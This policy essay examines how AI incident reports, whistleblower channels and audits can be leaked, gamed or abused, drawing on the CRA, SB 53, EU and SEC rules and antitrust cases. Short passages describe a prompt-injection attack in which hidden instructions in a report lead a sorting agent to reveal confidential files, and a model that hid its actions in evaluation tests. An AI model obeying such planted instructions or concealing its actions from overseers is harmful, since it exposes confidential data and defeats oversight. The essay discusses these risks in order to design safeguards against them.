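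Counts of attacks do not settle whether China is stockpiling zero-days, which are flaws with no patch yet. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the reporting rule a likely cause. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took this as a sign that fears of stockpiling had come true. But Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* counted five zero-days used by Chinese groups in 2024, down from 12 in 2023, and suggested that China might be stockpiling. Because both a rise and a fall have been read as signs of stockpiling, neither is strong evidence of it. Recorded Future also acknowledges that it may not see all the attacks.

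The loss to defenders is easier to see. A public CNCERT database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 and ten in 2022. At least one foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to the Chinese government but was not told about flaws that others had found in them.

Foreign companies have also become more careful about what they share with Chinese ones. Microsoft gives security firms early details of flaws so they can protect customers sooner. In July 2025 it cut back this access for firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, after investigating whether a leak had led to attacks on its SharePoint software, according to Claims Journal (2025). Microsoft says it now gives those firms general information six hours before a patch and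 no sample attack code.

Cary and Del Rosso accept that the Chinese system may have defensive value, because security firms with access to the reports could learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. They still advise the United States not to copy it. In their view, the US government could do little with the reports to protect private networks, and a shared database of flaws and intrusions would attract foreign spies.

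### Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU has adopted a narrower rule than China's for makers of connected hardware and software. Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires a manufacturer to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, but not flaws that nobody has exploited. Companies previously shared information about flaws mostly voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

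In October 2023, dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter against the draft. They argued that many government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws that they could not fix, and that attackers would try to steal the list. They also feared that governments would use it for spying, and asked the EU to ban such use and to require reports only after a fix was available.

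The EU kept the 24-hour warning but reduced what a thief could learn from it. The early notices describe the flaw only in general terms, and the detailed report is not due until 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. The national response team that first receives a notification normally passes it to its counterparts in the countries where the product is sold. It can delay this on security grounds, and a European Commission delegated act covers when teams may withhold notifications. The final text does not appear to contain the ban on intelligence use that the experts wanted.

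These safeguards will not stop every misuse. Response teams may also share some information with the authorities that enforce product rules, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. And a skilled attacker may need only a general description to work out where to look. But at least one attacker already knows about any flaw that a company has to report, so a leak would increase an existing danger.

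The reporting platform opened on schedule on 11 September 2026, and the duty to report is now in force, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). Ireland accepts notifications by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. That limit is sensible after what happened at the OCC, though an attacker could push reports back into email by knocking the platform offline. Reporting has been running for less than three months, which is too short a time to judge whether the safeguards work.

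### What the AI laws provide

California's SB 53 and Article 78 of the EU AI Act protect stored reports differently. Article 78 covers information that authorities obtain under the Act, including serious incident reports from developers of the most capable models.

| Protection | SB 53 | Article 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Collect less | Requires only four items in an incident report | Authorities may request only strictly necessary data and must delete it when they no longer need it |
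| Delay technical detail | No specific rule, but developers may amend a report later | No specific rule |
| Separate identities from content | Only in the anonymized yearly summary | No specific rule |
| Restrict and log access | Need-to-know access for reports on internal use; no logging rule | Adequate cybersecurity measures; no logging rule |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes, under the state's public records law | Duty of confidentiality, but no blanket exemption |
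| Set terms for sharing | The state must "strongly consider" security and trade secrets before sending reports to other public bodies | Foreign regulators may receive confidential information only under a confidentiality agreement |

The EU's duty to delete would have helped at CISA, which kept the chemical data for six months after it was no longer needed. Counsel Stack's text of the California reporting section contains no such duty.

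### Collecting less and waiting for a fix

An agency that collects less information has less for attackers to steal, but it may also find it harder to warn people after a breach. After the break-in, CISA had to ask chemical companies to warn the people whose data it held, because the law had not authorized it to collect their contact details. Short reports also teach other developers little about how to prevent the same failure.

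If officials inspect the full logs at the developer's offices instead, the agency could record a cryptographic hash of them when the developer files its report. A hash is a short code computed from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, and it reveals practically nothing about the contents. The agency could then detect later tampering without storing the logs, but not anything the developer had deleted or falsified beforehand.

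Agencies can also wait for technical details until a fix exists, as they do under the Cyber Resilience Act. In the meantime, other companies with the same weakness remain exposed. A short wait is tolerable for ordinary software flaws, which took an average of nine days to patch in 2018–2019, according to figures that Cary and Del Rosso cite. A model's tendency to deceive its developer may take far longer to fix, and the developer may never be sure that the fix worked. A rule for AI incidents therefore needs a deadline for the technical details, even if no fix exists by then. If other developers are in immediate danger, the agency should warn them earlier, telling them how to protect themselves while revealing as little as possible about the attack.

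### Separating names and limiting access

The agency can store a filer's name and contact details in a separate system and link them to the report only by a random case number. A thief who took the reports would not automatically learn who wrote them. Staff would need permission to look up a name, so follow-up questions would take longer. The agency also needs to remove names from the text of each report, but an account that only one engineer could have written will still identify its author.

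Mandatory reporting can work with this kind of protection. Pustozerova and colleagues note that European aviation rules combine a duty to report with compulsory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the people who report. But it is easier to hide which company had an incident in aviation, because the industry has far more companies.

Rivals may be able to work out a competitor's incidents even from totals. Suppose a yearly summary lists six incidents of one type, and a developer knows that it reported four of them. If only one other company trains comparable models, the other two probably happened at that company. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could file fake reports to make such inferences easier. They recommend using broad categories with enough reports in each, and leaving out narrative text. But the summary may then omit the rarest incidents, which other developers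 most need to hear about.

Restricting access limits how much one stolen password can expose. Logs then show what an intruder opened, if the agency keeps them on a separate system where the intruder can't alter them. Somebody also has to read the logs. At the OCC, the intrusion lasted more than a year and a half before Microsoft noticed it. But if access is too tight, an analyst who sees only one company's reports can't notice that three companies have had the same failure. A few analysts should be able to search across companies, with an alert if anyone copies a large number of files.

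The same limits should apply to software. An agency that receives a large number of reports may use an AI agent to sort them, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such an agent to disclose information. For example, a report from the public might contain hidden instructions telling the agent to reveal companies' files. The safest arrangement is to give the agent access only to the report it is sorting and no way to send data outside.

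### Public records and sharing between agencies

Without an exemption from public-records law, a rival could request a developer's reports. SB 53's exemption prevents that in California, but it also prevents a journalist from finding out whether Cal OES ignored a warning. Cal OES's yearly summary is a weak substitute because it covers only incidents the office has reviewed and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. A better rule would end the exemption after a few years unless the agency could show that a particular passage was still dangerous. Staff would have to review old reports and would sometimes misjudge what an attacker could use.

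The exemption does not by itself settle whether a litigant can obtain a report through a court. It applies only to California's public records law, so federal exemptions would determine whether a copy sent to the federal government stays confidential. The EU has no blanket exemption for AI incident reports. Its general law on access to documents protects commercial interests and investigations, but a strong enough public interest can override those protections.

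Each agency that receives a copy of a report gives attackers another place to steal it from. Suppose the EU's 27 national response teams and ENISA each kept a copy, and each had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year would be 1 − 0.98²⁸, or about 43%. Sharing the report with only three bodies would reduce that to about 6%, but a national team that never received the report could not warn companies in its country.

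SB 53 lets the state share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not require recipients to protect them as Cal OES must. The state may also share reports from employees, and the risks it must consider before doing so do not include exposing the employee. A written agreement could fill these gaps by requiring the recipient to match the sender's security, remove names, report any breach and delete the copy by a set date. It should also specify whether the recipient may use the report for intelligence work or to penalize the developer. Developers will be less candid if they can't tell who will read a report or what the reader may do with it.

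## Running whistleblower channels and dealing with strategic leaks

A developer's staff can tell an agency what the developer left out of its reports. They usually know more than outsiders, and they can lose their jobs for speaking up. The laws that protect them can also protect an employee who wants to hurt the company or profit from its secrets.

### California's two levels of protection

SB 53 gives special whistleblower rights to "covered employees", the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem, according to the act as published by the California Legislature.

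Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a violation of law to a government agency. This protection is more useful now that a large developer violates SB 53 if it departs from its own safety framework. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the resulting wider range of reportable problems the act's major success.

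Contractors have neither protection. An early version of SB 53 covered them, but amendments removed them, according to the California State Assembly analysis. AI companies often hire contractors to test their models for dangerous behavior, so some of the people most likely to notice a problem can lose their contracts for reporting it. It is also unclear which employees are "covered". The Institute for Law & AI thinks the term could include everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team.

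Cal OES, which runs the state's incident portal, is not on the special list of recipients. The general law protects an employee who tells Cal OES about a violation, but one who reports a lawful but dangerous practice there appears to have no protection. Legislators could fix this by adding Cal OES to the list. Until they do, the portal should warn employees of this gap before they file.

To win a retaliation case, a covered employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same anyway. A court can temporarily block the punishment while the case continues. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters a large developer more.

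New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, but staff there aren't necessarily worse off. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a serious danger, even if it threatens only one person.

### The EU Directive and the AI Office's inbox

European law covers many more people. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) protects anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, former employees and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives whom the company might punish instead. The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. That protection took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026).

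A European employee can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The Directive protects public disclosure only in narrower circumstances:

- The employee has already gone to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action within three months (six in justified cases).
- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public.
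- The employee has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or would probably achieve nothing.

SB 53's special rights do not extend to public disclosure at all.

The AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. People who work for or with developers of general-purpose models can send documents anonymously, then answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

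Staff outside the EU can use the channel too, but the Directive protects them from retaliation only if EU law governs their contracts, according to AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers. SB 53's list of recipients does not include foreign regulators, so a researcher in San Francisco who used the channel might have no protection in either the EU or the US unless a court read California's general law to include foreign agencies.

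The AI Office has two other routes, and both require complainants to give their names. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that one handles complaints about certain AI systems, and the other is for businesses that build products on a developer's model and believe the developer has broken its duties. The accused company can see the file when it defends itself.

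This is a sensible way to allocate anonymity, because an insider risks their career, while a business customer may be using the complaint to win a commercial dispute. But none of the three routes suits a member of the public who thinks a developer has concealed a serious incident.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Congress on 15 May 2025. The bill would protect people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations" to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

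In June 2026 the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still in the Senate committee that first received it. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reported that 22 groups had backed the bill and argued that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage AI staff from talking to the government.

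| | SB 53's special rights | California's general law | EU Directive | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All employees | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Violations of law | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | AI security vulnerabilities and AI violations |
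| To whom | Attorney General, a federal authority, certain colleagues | Government agencies, certain colleagues | The company, an authority, sometimes the public | Congress, the Justice Department, managers |
| Standard of belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| In force | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the SEC pays for

None of the laws now in force pays AI whistleblowers. The main precedent is the SEC's award program, which Congress created in 2010. A person who volunteers original information receives 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the sanctions in the case exceed $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports awards of more than $60 million to 48 people in the year to September 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158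 million the following year.

The same formula would work badly in California. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a single violation could never exceed the SEC's threshold. Even without the threshold, the award would be at most $300,000, which is small next to the pay a senior AI researcher would put at risk. In Europe, the same percentages of a €300 million fine would be €30 million to €90 million, enough for people to search for violations as a business.

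The prospect of money also brings in a lot of tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The same two had sent about 14,000 the year before and 7,000 the year before that, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*. Over the three years, they sent roughly 33,000 tips, compared with about 37,000 from everyone else.

The SEC can permanently bar people from its whistleblower program if they file three or more frivolous claims for an award, including claims with no plausible connection to the tips they sent. It barred five people in fiscal 2025. Frivolous tips don't count toward the three, so someone who sent thousands of worthless tips but never claimed an award would not be barred under this rule.

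An AI agency that pays no awards would have to bar people based on their reports instead, and might then miss a report that mattered. The EU Directive takes a milder approach. Countries may let authorities close a repetitive report that adds nothing meaningful to an earlier one, as long as they tell the sender why, and may let them handle serious breaches first when many reports arrive at once. Someone who files repeatedly can therefore still get a hearing if they eventually find real evidence.

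### Whether a hacker could collect

ALPHV had little chance of an award for its complaint about MeridianLink because the SEC pays only individuals, and only after they identify themselves. A lone hacker could meet both conditions, even after filing anonymously through a lawyer.

Other rules would probably stop the payment. The SEC does not credit information if a US court has found that the person obtained it through a crime, and it cannot pay anyone convicted of a crime related to the case. Both exclusions depend on a court, so a hacker who has not been prosecuted is not automatically ineligible. But claiming the award would identify the hacker to prosecutors and come close to confessing.

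The EU Directive offers no financial reward, but it shields whistleblowers from liability for how they obtained information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. An engineer who copies a safety report they are allowed to open would normally keep this protection, but someone who breaks into a colleague's account would not.

An agency should decide whom to protect or pay based on how they got their documents, but it should read the documents even if they were stolen, because stolen evidence that a model is dangerous is still evidence. If the agency acts on the documents without rewarding the thief, it gives other thieves little encouragement. It should also ask every tipster how they got their documents, since a thief might submit them through someone with a cleaner record.

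### Tips from short sellers

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, then profits if bad news about the company lets them buy the shares back for less. Some short sellers investigate companies thoroughly and find frauds that auditors missed. They can collect SEC whistleblower awards because the program accepts a tipster's "independent analysis" as well as inside knowledge. Carson Block, founder of the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, reportedly received about $14 million for information about the advertising company Focus Media.

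The case for paying whistleblower awards to short sellers is that an award gives them a reason to collect evidence that will hold up. Suppose a short seller has sold $50 million of borrowed shares in a listed AI developer. If an alarming report cuts the price by 10% in a day, the short seller makes $5 million, even if the report later proves false. If the SEC eventually collects $10 million from the developer, the award is worth $1 million to $3 million. Unlike the trading profit, the award depends on the SEC proving something.

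A short seller who tips off the SEC can earn a whistleblower award, but the award arrives years later and is smaller than the trading profit, so it may not change what the short seller does. The SEC might also be paying for research that the short seller would have published anyway. And a tip can help the short seller manipulate the price, because saying "we have reported this to the regulator" makes a weak allegation sound official.

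There is some evidence that short sellers spread false reports. In *Short and Distort* (2020), the law professor Joshua Mitts studied 1,720 pseudonymous articles attacking mid-sized and large companies, published between 2010 and 2017. Share prices tended to fall and then sharply recover, which Mitts attributed to manipulative options trading by the articles' authors. The study covered public articles rather than tips to a regulator, and it provides little evidence about short sellers who sign their work.

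On balance, an agency with an award program should let short sellers claim awards if they disclose their positions. An agency without one should read their tips like anyone else's. The EU Directive would not protect a typical short seller as a whistleblower, because the analysis comes from public documents and not from working with the company. That seems right, since a short seller has no job at the company to lose.

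### How many reports are true

NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies, publishes the best-known figures on how often such reports are confirmed. In recent years, the typical company in its data has confirmed between 40% and 50% of the reports it closed. Most of these reports concern ordinary workplace matters such as harassment or expenses. An AI agency could see a very different rate, because it is much harder to establish whether a model "deceived" its developer than whether a manager falsified a receipt.

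An unconfirmed report may still be accurate, since the investigator may have lacked the evidence or skill to check it, or may not have tried very hard. The SEC's figures are even less informative about accuracy, because awards come years after the tips and many accurate tips never lead to a penalty of more than $1 million. Its 48 award recipients in fiscal 2025 equal 0.3% of that year's tips, excluding those from the two prolific senders.

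Data on deliberately false reports is much weaker. The *Whistleblowing Report 2021*, a survey of European companies by the University of Applied Sciences of the Grisons, put the share of abusive reports at roughly one in ten. The companies made that judgment themselves, often about accusations against their own managers. Some will have called honest mistakes malicious, which raises the figure, while others will have believed skilful liars, which lowers it. The true share could therefore be higher or lower.

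Better figures on knowingly false reports are unlikely to come soon. The EU Directive calls for governments to count reports, investigations and outcomes, but not knowingly false reports. California's Attorney General must publish an anonymized summary of covered employees' reports every year from January 2027. The summary would be more useful if it separated reports that investigators confirmed, reports they could not confirm, honest mistakes and lies. But with only a few reports a year, this breakdown could identify the people who made them.

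### Selective extracts and timing

Suppose a developer's internal evaluation finds that a model hid its actions in 12 of 400 tests, and a second evaluation after a fix finds none in 400. Someone who leaks only the first evaluation misleads the public, even though the document is genuine. A company can also mislead the public by publishing only the second. If the agency can require the developer to produce the whole series of tests, it can correct either false impression.

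Regulators shouldn't treat a leak as proof of bad faith just because it comes at a damaging time. A leak just before a launch can help a rival, but that is also when a warning does the most good. The same applies before a share offering, because investors need bad news before they buy, and before a verdict, because a judge or jury can't consider evidence that surfaces afterward.

How long the leaker waited is a better sign of a strategic leak than how close the leak came to a launch. An engineer who reports a problem within days of finding it has done nothing suspicious, even if the launch is a week away. But one who found the problem nine months earlier and saved it for the launch left the public at risk in the meantime. The SEC already penalizes this kind of delay and reduced eight whistleblower awards for it in fiscal 2025. Some people wait because they are afraid or because they tried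 the company's internal channel first, so an agency should ask why the person waited before drawing a conclusion.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

Outsiders can also gain from exposing a developer. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages.

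Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which it said had exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards. Both accounts appear in eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).

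Cathedral and Anthropic each had a commercial reason to tell the story its own way. A break-in at a famous AI company is good publicity for a security startup, and Anthropic's customers want to hear that their data is safe. We can't infer from these motives who was right. Both companies say that somebody got in, but they disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral had permission for what it did.

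The whistleblower laws would give Cathedral little protection. It does not appear to have learned about the weakness by working for Anthropic, and if its access was a crime, the EU Directive would not excuse it. Outside researchers depend mainly on bug bounty rules written by the company they are testing. Those rules protect customers from reckless testing, but they also let the company decide which of its critics count as legitimate.

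An agency can avoid taking sides by separating the dispute over what the researchers accessed from the dispute over whether they had permission. It can investigate the first by comparing the company's access logs with the researchers' records, and leave the second to prosecutors or the courts. If it waited for a decision on whether the research was lawful before examining the flaw, the flaw could stay open for months.

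### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Companies can abuse these rules too, by treating an honest report as misconduct. Safety information is usually confidential, so almost any disclosure to an outsider breaks some company policy. The company can then punish the employee for the breach without proving that they lied or discussing the danger they reported.

On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The three were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

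They disputed the company's account in a public letter to its safety oversight groups. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

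OpenAI responded that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and called the researchers' conduct a "breach of trust", but did not explain further (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about handling information while doing what they thought their job required. Without knowing what they shared, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who broke the same rule for a reason unrelated to safety.

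Under SB 53, that question arises only after an employee has shown that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. METR is a private nonprofit, so the law does not protect disclosures to it, even though OpenAI had invited METR in. The researchers would need to show that they had also raised the matter with a manager, a suitable colleague or the government. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 also does not protect evaluators from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation.

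Legislators could close this gap by protecting disclosures to an evaluator the developer has hired, if they concern the subject the evaluator was hired to examine. The downside would be modest, since the evaluator would normally already be bound to keep secrets. A developer might respond by hiring fewer evaluators or narrowing their assignments, so the change would work best alongside a duty to have independent evaluations.

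Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. A developer can reduce that effect by having someone outside the employee's chain of command review such a dismissal first and telling staff which rule the person broke.

The EU Directive goes further against this kind of abuse. It requires penalties for companies that obstruct reporting or bring vexatious lawsuits against whistleblowers, and it forbids contracts that waive whistleblowers' rights. Whistleblowers sued for revealing trade secrets can ask the court to dismiss the case if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach.

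### Choosing the rules for a channel

The preamble to the EU's whistleblower directive states that a whistleblower's motives "should be irrelevant" to protection. The directive does not protect people who pass on unsubstantiated rumors or knowingly report false information. If protection required pure motives, a company's lawyers would have a reason to search an employee's messages for resentment. They would often find some, because people who have spent months warning their managers tend to be angry. The directive's reasonable belief test does protect some spiteful people, but only if they had grounds for what they said.

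SB 53's internal channel is open to anyone on the safety staff who believes "in good faith" that a danger exists, but the act protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. An employee could therefore use the channel properly to report a hunch, lose their anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punished them. The simplest fix is to protect everyone who is entitled to use the channel. This would protect some weak reports, but only the company would have seen them.

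**Penalties.** Suppose an employee is 70% sure that a model deceived its developer, and the law imposes a $50,000 fine for any report that proves wrong. Reporting would cost the employee $15,000 on average and bring no personal gain. If the law fined only people who knew their report was false, and investigators mistook one honest error in 50 for a lie, the average cost would fall to $300. The Directive takes this approach by requiring countries to penalize knowingly false reports and provide compensation for the damage they cause. Some liars will escape because it is hard to prove what they knew, but it is reasonable to accept this so that people who are only 70% sure will come forward.

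Internal reporting lets a company fix a problem quickly without spreading its secrets, but it also gives a dishonest manager time to hide evidence. Staff should therefore be free to go straight to the regulator, as they are in California and Europe. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting but encourages it: people who used the company's own system can receive a larger award. Delaying protection for public disclosure makes strategic leaks harder to justify, because a leaker who never tried the regulator has to explain why. A three-month delay is long if a model is about to launch, so the exception for imminent danger is essential.

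An agency can do little with an anonymous letter that leaves out the date of an incident. An inbox that allows anonymous two-way contact, like the AI Office's, lets the agency ask for the date and for details that only someone with real access would know. A person who invented the report will often get these details wrong. But a company's agent might pose as a whistleblower to find out what the regulator knows, so staff should ask open questions and avoid mentioning evidence from other sources.

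**Financial positions.** A reporting form should ask whether the sender, or anyone paying them, stands to gain if the company loses value or delays a product. It should also ask about plans to trade, because a short seller can truthfully disclose a position and then close it an hour after the news breaks. Employees should only have to give a general answer, such as "I own shares in the company", because an exact number could identify them. People who intend to deceive may lie on the form, but prosecutors can prove that lie more easily than they can prove that someone lied about what they believed about a model. The agency should use the answers to decide how carefully to check a report and whether to keep its inquiry quiet, but never to dismiss a report.

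## Protecting certification and audits from rivals and fraud

An auditor can learn as much about a developer as an insider can. Regulators and customers rely on the auditor's finding, so people have a reason to corrupt it. A rival can challenge a certificate to delay a release, or help write the standard so that other companies fail it. A company can obtain a certificate it doesn't deserve, and an auditor can sell leniency or threaten a bad finding. The best-known legal precedents for these abuses concern boilers, electrical wiring and drugs.

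### A competitor's letter about boilers

In 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the US market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a short time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the heating boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Most states had made ASME's code law.

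James and other executives met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a question to send ASME about devices with a delay. ASME's staff passed the question to the chairman, who drafted the answer. The reply, on ASME letterhead, suggested that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller then used the letter to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product was unsafe. ASME sent a clarification after Hydrolevel complained, but Hydrolevel kept losing business and eventually sold its assets for salvage value.

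In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law for a scheme by its volunteers, although ASME had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The volunteers had acted with ASME's apparent authority, and the Court reasoned that liability would encourage such organizations to police the people who speak for them.

An AI standards body could do similar damage with an informal opinion about a competitor's safeguards. It can reduce this risk by having someone without a stake in the answer sign every interpretation, and by publishing who asked for it. Some companies will stop asking honest questions as a result, because a question may reveal what they are building.

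### A packed vote on plastic pipe

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 its members voted on whether to approve plastic conduit, the pipe that protects wiring in buildings. Steel producers feared the competition and had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. One producer, Allied Tube, recruited 155 of them, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and a sales director's wife. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

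The association's board found that the steel producers had got around its rules without breaking them. Indian Head, a maker of plastic conduit, sued, and a jury put its lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this argument because the association was a private body and many of its voters had a financial interest in the result.

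AI developers have a similar opportunity wherever a law refers to "best practices" without defining them. If a few large labs define those practices, they can choose tests that suit their own models. A standards body could limit how many votes each company or interest group casts. But most people who understand frontier models work for the labs that build them, so strict limits would exclude much of the expertise.

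### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

Anyone can petition the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take or refrain from an action. Makers of brand-name drugs have used these "citizen petitions" to argue against the approval of cheaper generic versions. Even a petition that fails can be worth filing if it delays approval. If a drug earns $300 million a year, a five-month delay protects up to $125 million in sales, far more than a petition costs to write.

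In 2007 Congress barred the FDA from delaying approval of a generic drug because of a petition unless the delay was necessary to protect public health. Congress gave the agency 180 days to answer and later cut that to 150. Petitioners must certify when they learned of the information they rely on and who is paying them. The FDA can also reject a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

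The petitions continued. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions: Long, Late-Filed, and At-Last Denied*, studied petitions covered by the new rules between 2011 and 2015 and found that the FDA denied 92%. Companies filed 39% of the petitions within six months of the expiration of a patent or other exclusive right, and the FDA denied 98% of those. Such late filing suggests that many companies mainly wanted to gain time, although a denied petition is not necessarily dishonest. The FDA has complained to Congress that responding to these petitions takes staff away from other work.

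### When a petition is a sham

US antitrust law generally protects people who petition the government, even if they hope to hurt a competitor. The exception is a "sham". In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) the Supreme Court set a two-part test for lawsuits, which courts also apply to many petitions to agencies:

1. The claim is objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could realistically expect it to succeed.
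2. The person who brought it wanted to hurt a competitor through the process itself, such as its cost and delay, and not through the outcome.

A court considers motive only if the claim fails the first part, so a company that files a plausible complaint purely to delay a rival is safe. Some appeals courts are stricter about a long series of filings and ask whether the company filed them without regard to merit.

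The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to use the exception against ViroPharma, which sold the antibiotic Vancocin. The FTC alleged that the company made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits between 2006 and 2012 to keep generic versions off the market. The FDA rejected ViroPharma's petition in April 2012 and approved generics the same day.

The FTC did not sue until 2017, after the drug company Shire had acquired ViroPharma. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. The statute the FTC relied on allowed it to sue in federal court only over a violation that was under way or about to happen, and ViroPharma had stopped years earlier. The courts never finally decided whether the filings were a sham.

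Antitrust law is a weak defense for an AI developer whose rival floods a regulator with complaints. The rival only has to make an arguable case, and definitions such as "materially increased catastrophic risk" leave room for argument. Even a developer that could prove the complaints were a sham would probably do so long after its planned launch date. Agencies need procedures that keep rivals from profiting from delay.

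### False certificates and lenient auditors

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a US startup that automates compliance paperwork, of falsely convincing hundreds of customers that they met security and privacy rules. The author alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and that audit firms approved its reports without proper checks. Delve denied this and said independent auditors issue the final reports. If the accusation is right, many of the customers were victims too, because they had paid for a real audit.

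A company can also deceive an honest auditor. In December 2025 US prosecutors charged a former manager at a government contractor with hiding security weaknesses in a cloud service from the assessors who checked it for federal use. Those charges are allegations. In an established case, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the inspection company TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The implant maker's staff knew when inspectors were coming and hid the evidence.

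The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and their factories reduced their pollution.

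Repeat checks and regulator-assigned auditors both reduce the incentive to write lenient reports. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, the expected loss is $4 million. If the auditor would lose $30 million by being caught writing a lenient report, leniency is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above about 13%. Repeat checks raise that chance. If a regulator assigns the auditors, they no longer risk losing the client over a harsh report.

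The improvement might be smaller for AI audits, because a judgment that an AI model is safe is harder to check than a smoke reading. Two honest experts could test the same model and disagree.

### Certificates and audits in current AI law

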